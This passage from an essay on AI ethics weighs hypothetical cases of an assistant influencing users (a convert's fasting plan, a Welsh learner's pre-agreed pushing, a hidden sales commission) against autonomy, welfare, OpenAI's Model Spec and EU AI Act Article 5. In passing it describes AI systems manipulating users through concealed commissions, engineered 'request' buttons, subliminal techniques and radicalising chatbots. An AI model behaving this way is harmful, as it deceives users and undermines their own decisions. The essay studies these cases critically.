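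The commitment appears to be Simon's own, since he sought it out and would be sorry to lose it. If he had begun asking the assistant to settle every religious question for him, that would raise some doubt. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* distinguishes a person who seeks direction on minor decisions from one who delegates all decisions. Asking which days are fasts is a minor question, unlike asking whether he is holy enough to see his brother at Christmas.

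Simon's welfare is the hardest thing to judge. He has less comfort and fewer friends, but he has more of what he now wants, and perhaps a new community. If his religion is true, he may also be gaining something far more important than comfort. An assistant can't weigh these gains and losses without taking a view on whether God exists, and its developer shouldn't take one on Simon's behalf.

The law gives little guidance on an ordinary case like this. The Commission's account of distorted decisions includes the forming of opinions and beliefs, so religious influence isn't exempt. Article 5(1)(b) may also protect religious minorities. But the system would have to exploit a vulnerability that Simon has because he belongs to such a group, and answering his questions about fasting doesn't do that. In the Commission's much more extreme example, a chatbot uses migrants' discontent to push them towards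 extremist views and violence.

If Simon took insulin for diabetes, long fasts could be dangerous, and an assistant that knew this and wrote the plan without a warning would be seriously at fault. The verdict would also change if the assistant had told him that his doubts were a temptation to resist, because that would have given him a reason to distrust any later thought of easing off.

The assistant should include the tradition's own reasons for moderation and suggest that he discuss the plan with his priest. It could also ask about the rest of his life, but that question is the most likely to be condescending. Many people would ask a convert about his old friends but not think to ask Owen, who also spends hours alone with a demanding practice. A developer could check for this with two users who report the same hours, tiredness and lost friendships, one because of prayer and the other because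 of the violin. If the assistant expresses concern only about the first, it is treating faith itself as a sign that something is wrong.

### A learner who asked to be pushed

In January, Frances signs up for a Welsh exam in June. She knows she gives things up, so she tells the assistant to push her every evening until the exam, even if she says she wants to quit. In April she writes, "I want to stop now."

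Frances's instruction in January makes the pushing acceptable at first. The Commission's guidelines give a stronger example, a system that teaches a foreign language with subliminal techniques. The Commission doesn't consider this manipulative if the system is open about what it does and the user freely consents. She consented to something much milder. But her consent to pressure is weak if she can't withdraw it, and her message in April may be an attempt to do so.

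The message may also be the kind she predicted. The assistant can't tell from five words whether she is tired tonight or has decided that she no longer wants to learn Welsh. Under OpenAI's guidance, the assistant can remind her of something she may have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. That rules out continuing to push because she will probably be grateful in June. The assistant can still remind her once: "In January you asked me not to let you give up. Do you want a night off, or do you want to end this?"

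Frances could have prevented the problem by agreeing on a way out at the start. Suppose the lessons end only if she asks to stop on two evenings in a row, and the assistant leaves her alone on the evening of the first request. If a passing wish to quit comes on one evening in ten, independently of the evening before, it will come about ten times in 100 evenings. It will come on two particular evenings in a row with a probability of

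0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or about once in 100 evenings. In practice, bad evenings often come together, so the rule would let more passing moods through than this. But it costs a person who has really decided only one day.

The assistant should be more willing to let Frances out of her arrangement than a casino should be to let a gambler out of a ban, because a gambler let back in could be ruined that night. If Frances stops by mistake, she loses a few lessons and can start again on Thursday. Some learners who are allowed to stop will quit and regret it, and a promise to push may motivate people less if they know how easily they can cancel it. But if the assistant refuses, it will keep nagging Frances every night after she has asked it to leave her alone.

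### The five verdicts

The table gives the verdict on each case as described, without the changed facts.

| Case | Influence | Commitment | Welfare | OpenAI's Model Spec | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen, guitar | Passes | His own | Better off | Consistent | Not prohibited |
| Colin, injury | Fails | Doubtful | Worse off | Inconsistent | Possibly prohibited |
| Helen, records | Fails | Her own | Unclear | Inconsistent with honesty and transparency | Probably not prohibited |
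| Simon, fasting | Passes if the plan includes the tradition's cautions | His own | Depends on the theory, and on whether his religion is true | Consistent if he knows the risks and makes the choice | Not prohibited |
| Frances, Welsh | Passes until she withdraws her consent | Her own in January, perhaps not in April | Unclear | Consistent if the assistant reminds her once and lets her stop | Not prohibited |

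Owen and Colin are easy to judge because the tests agree. In the other three cases, the verdict depends on which test has priority.

### When the tests disagree

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, train engineers and reviewers to expect this kind of conflict, because measures to protect people often clash with measures to respect their autonomy. They ask trainees to look for a measure that serves both aims and, if they can't find one, to justify which aim they put first. Helen's monthly total serves both, because it protects her savings by giving her a better basis for her own decision.

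Simon's case sets autonomy against welfare. One could argue that autonomy should decide, because the fast affects mainly him and outsiders have a long record of misjudging religious lives. Someone who puts welfare first would reply that the assistant can see him getting more tired and isolated, and that a decent friend would not keep writing stricter plans. Requiring both would mean helping only if the commitment is his own and he is no worse off for it. This protects him best if he is making a mistake, but it also means that a healthy adult can't get a fasting plan unless an AI assistant approves of how he lives.

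Suppose next that Helen has $6,000 of free income. She is enjoying herself and can afford it, but the company has hidden its commission. Under the welfare test, she has no complaint. Under the autonomy test, she does, because the company kept back a fact she needed to weigh its advice. The case for autonomy is much stronger here than the case for welfare, since telling her would not make her worse off. A test that requires both gives the same answer as the autonomy test, because hiding the commission is enough to fail it.

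Frances's case is partly a conflict within autonomy, because she gave one instruction in January and another in April. Those who favour autonomy would usually follow the later instruction, provided she remembers why she made the arrangement. Those who favour welfare would ask whether she will be glad in June, and might let the assistant keep pushing if most learners in her position are. A rule combining the two views would let the assistant push only while she still agrees to it and is likely to benefit. She could then always leave, and the assistant would also have to stop pushing if the lessons were making her miserable and she was too stubborn to say so.

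EU law combines the tests differently. Article 5 bans manipulation only when it comes with significant harm. The Commission accepts that a chatbot could use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking without breaking the ban, because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. Anyone who thinks that manipulation wrongs people even when it helps them will find this too lenient. The harm requirement is easier to defend as a limit on heavy fines, and the Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so high. It would be a poor standard for designing an assistant, because a company could hide commissions from any customer who could afford them without significant harm.

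It makes sense to design the assistant to treat what it starts differently from what the user requests. Nobody asked for Helen's sixteen extra suggestions or Colin's speech about champions, so the company loses little by requiring them to meet both standards, respecting the user's judgment and being likely to do the user good. When Simon asks for a fasting plan, refusing would deny him something he wants, so autonomy should carry more weight. The assistant should tell him the risks and then help, unless the danger is serious.

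Companies could exploit this distinction by getting users to make the requests. If an assistant ends each reply with a button labeled "Show me something rarer", Helen technically asks for every record she sees. Requests she makes by pressing the button should therefore count as the company's suggestions. Requests in her own words are better evidence that the idea was hers, but a year of using the buttons may have influenced those too.
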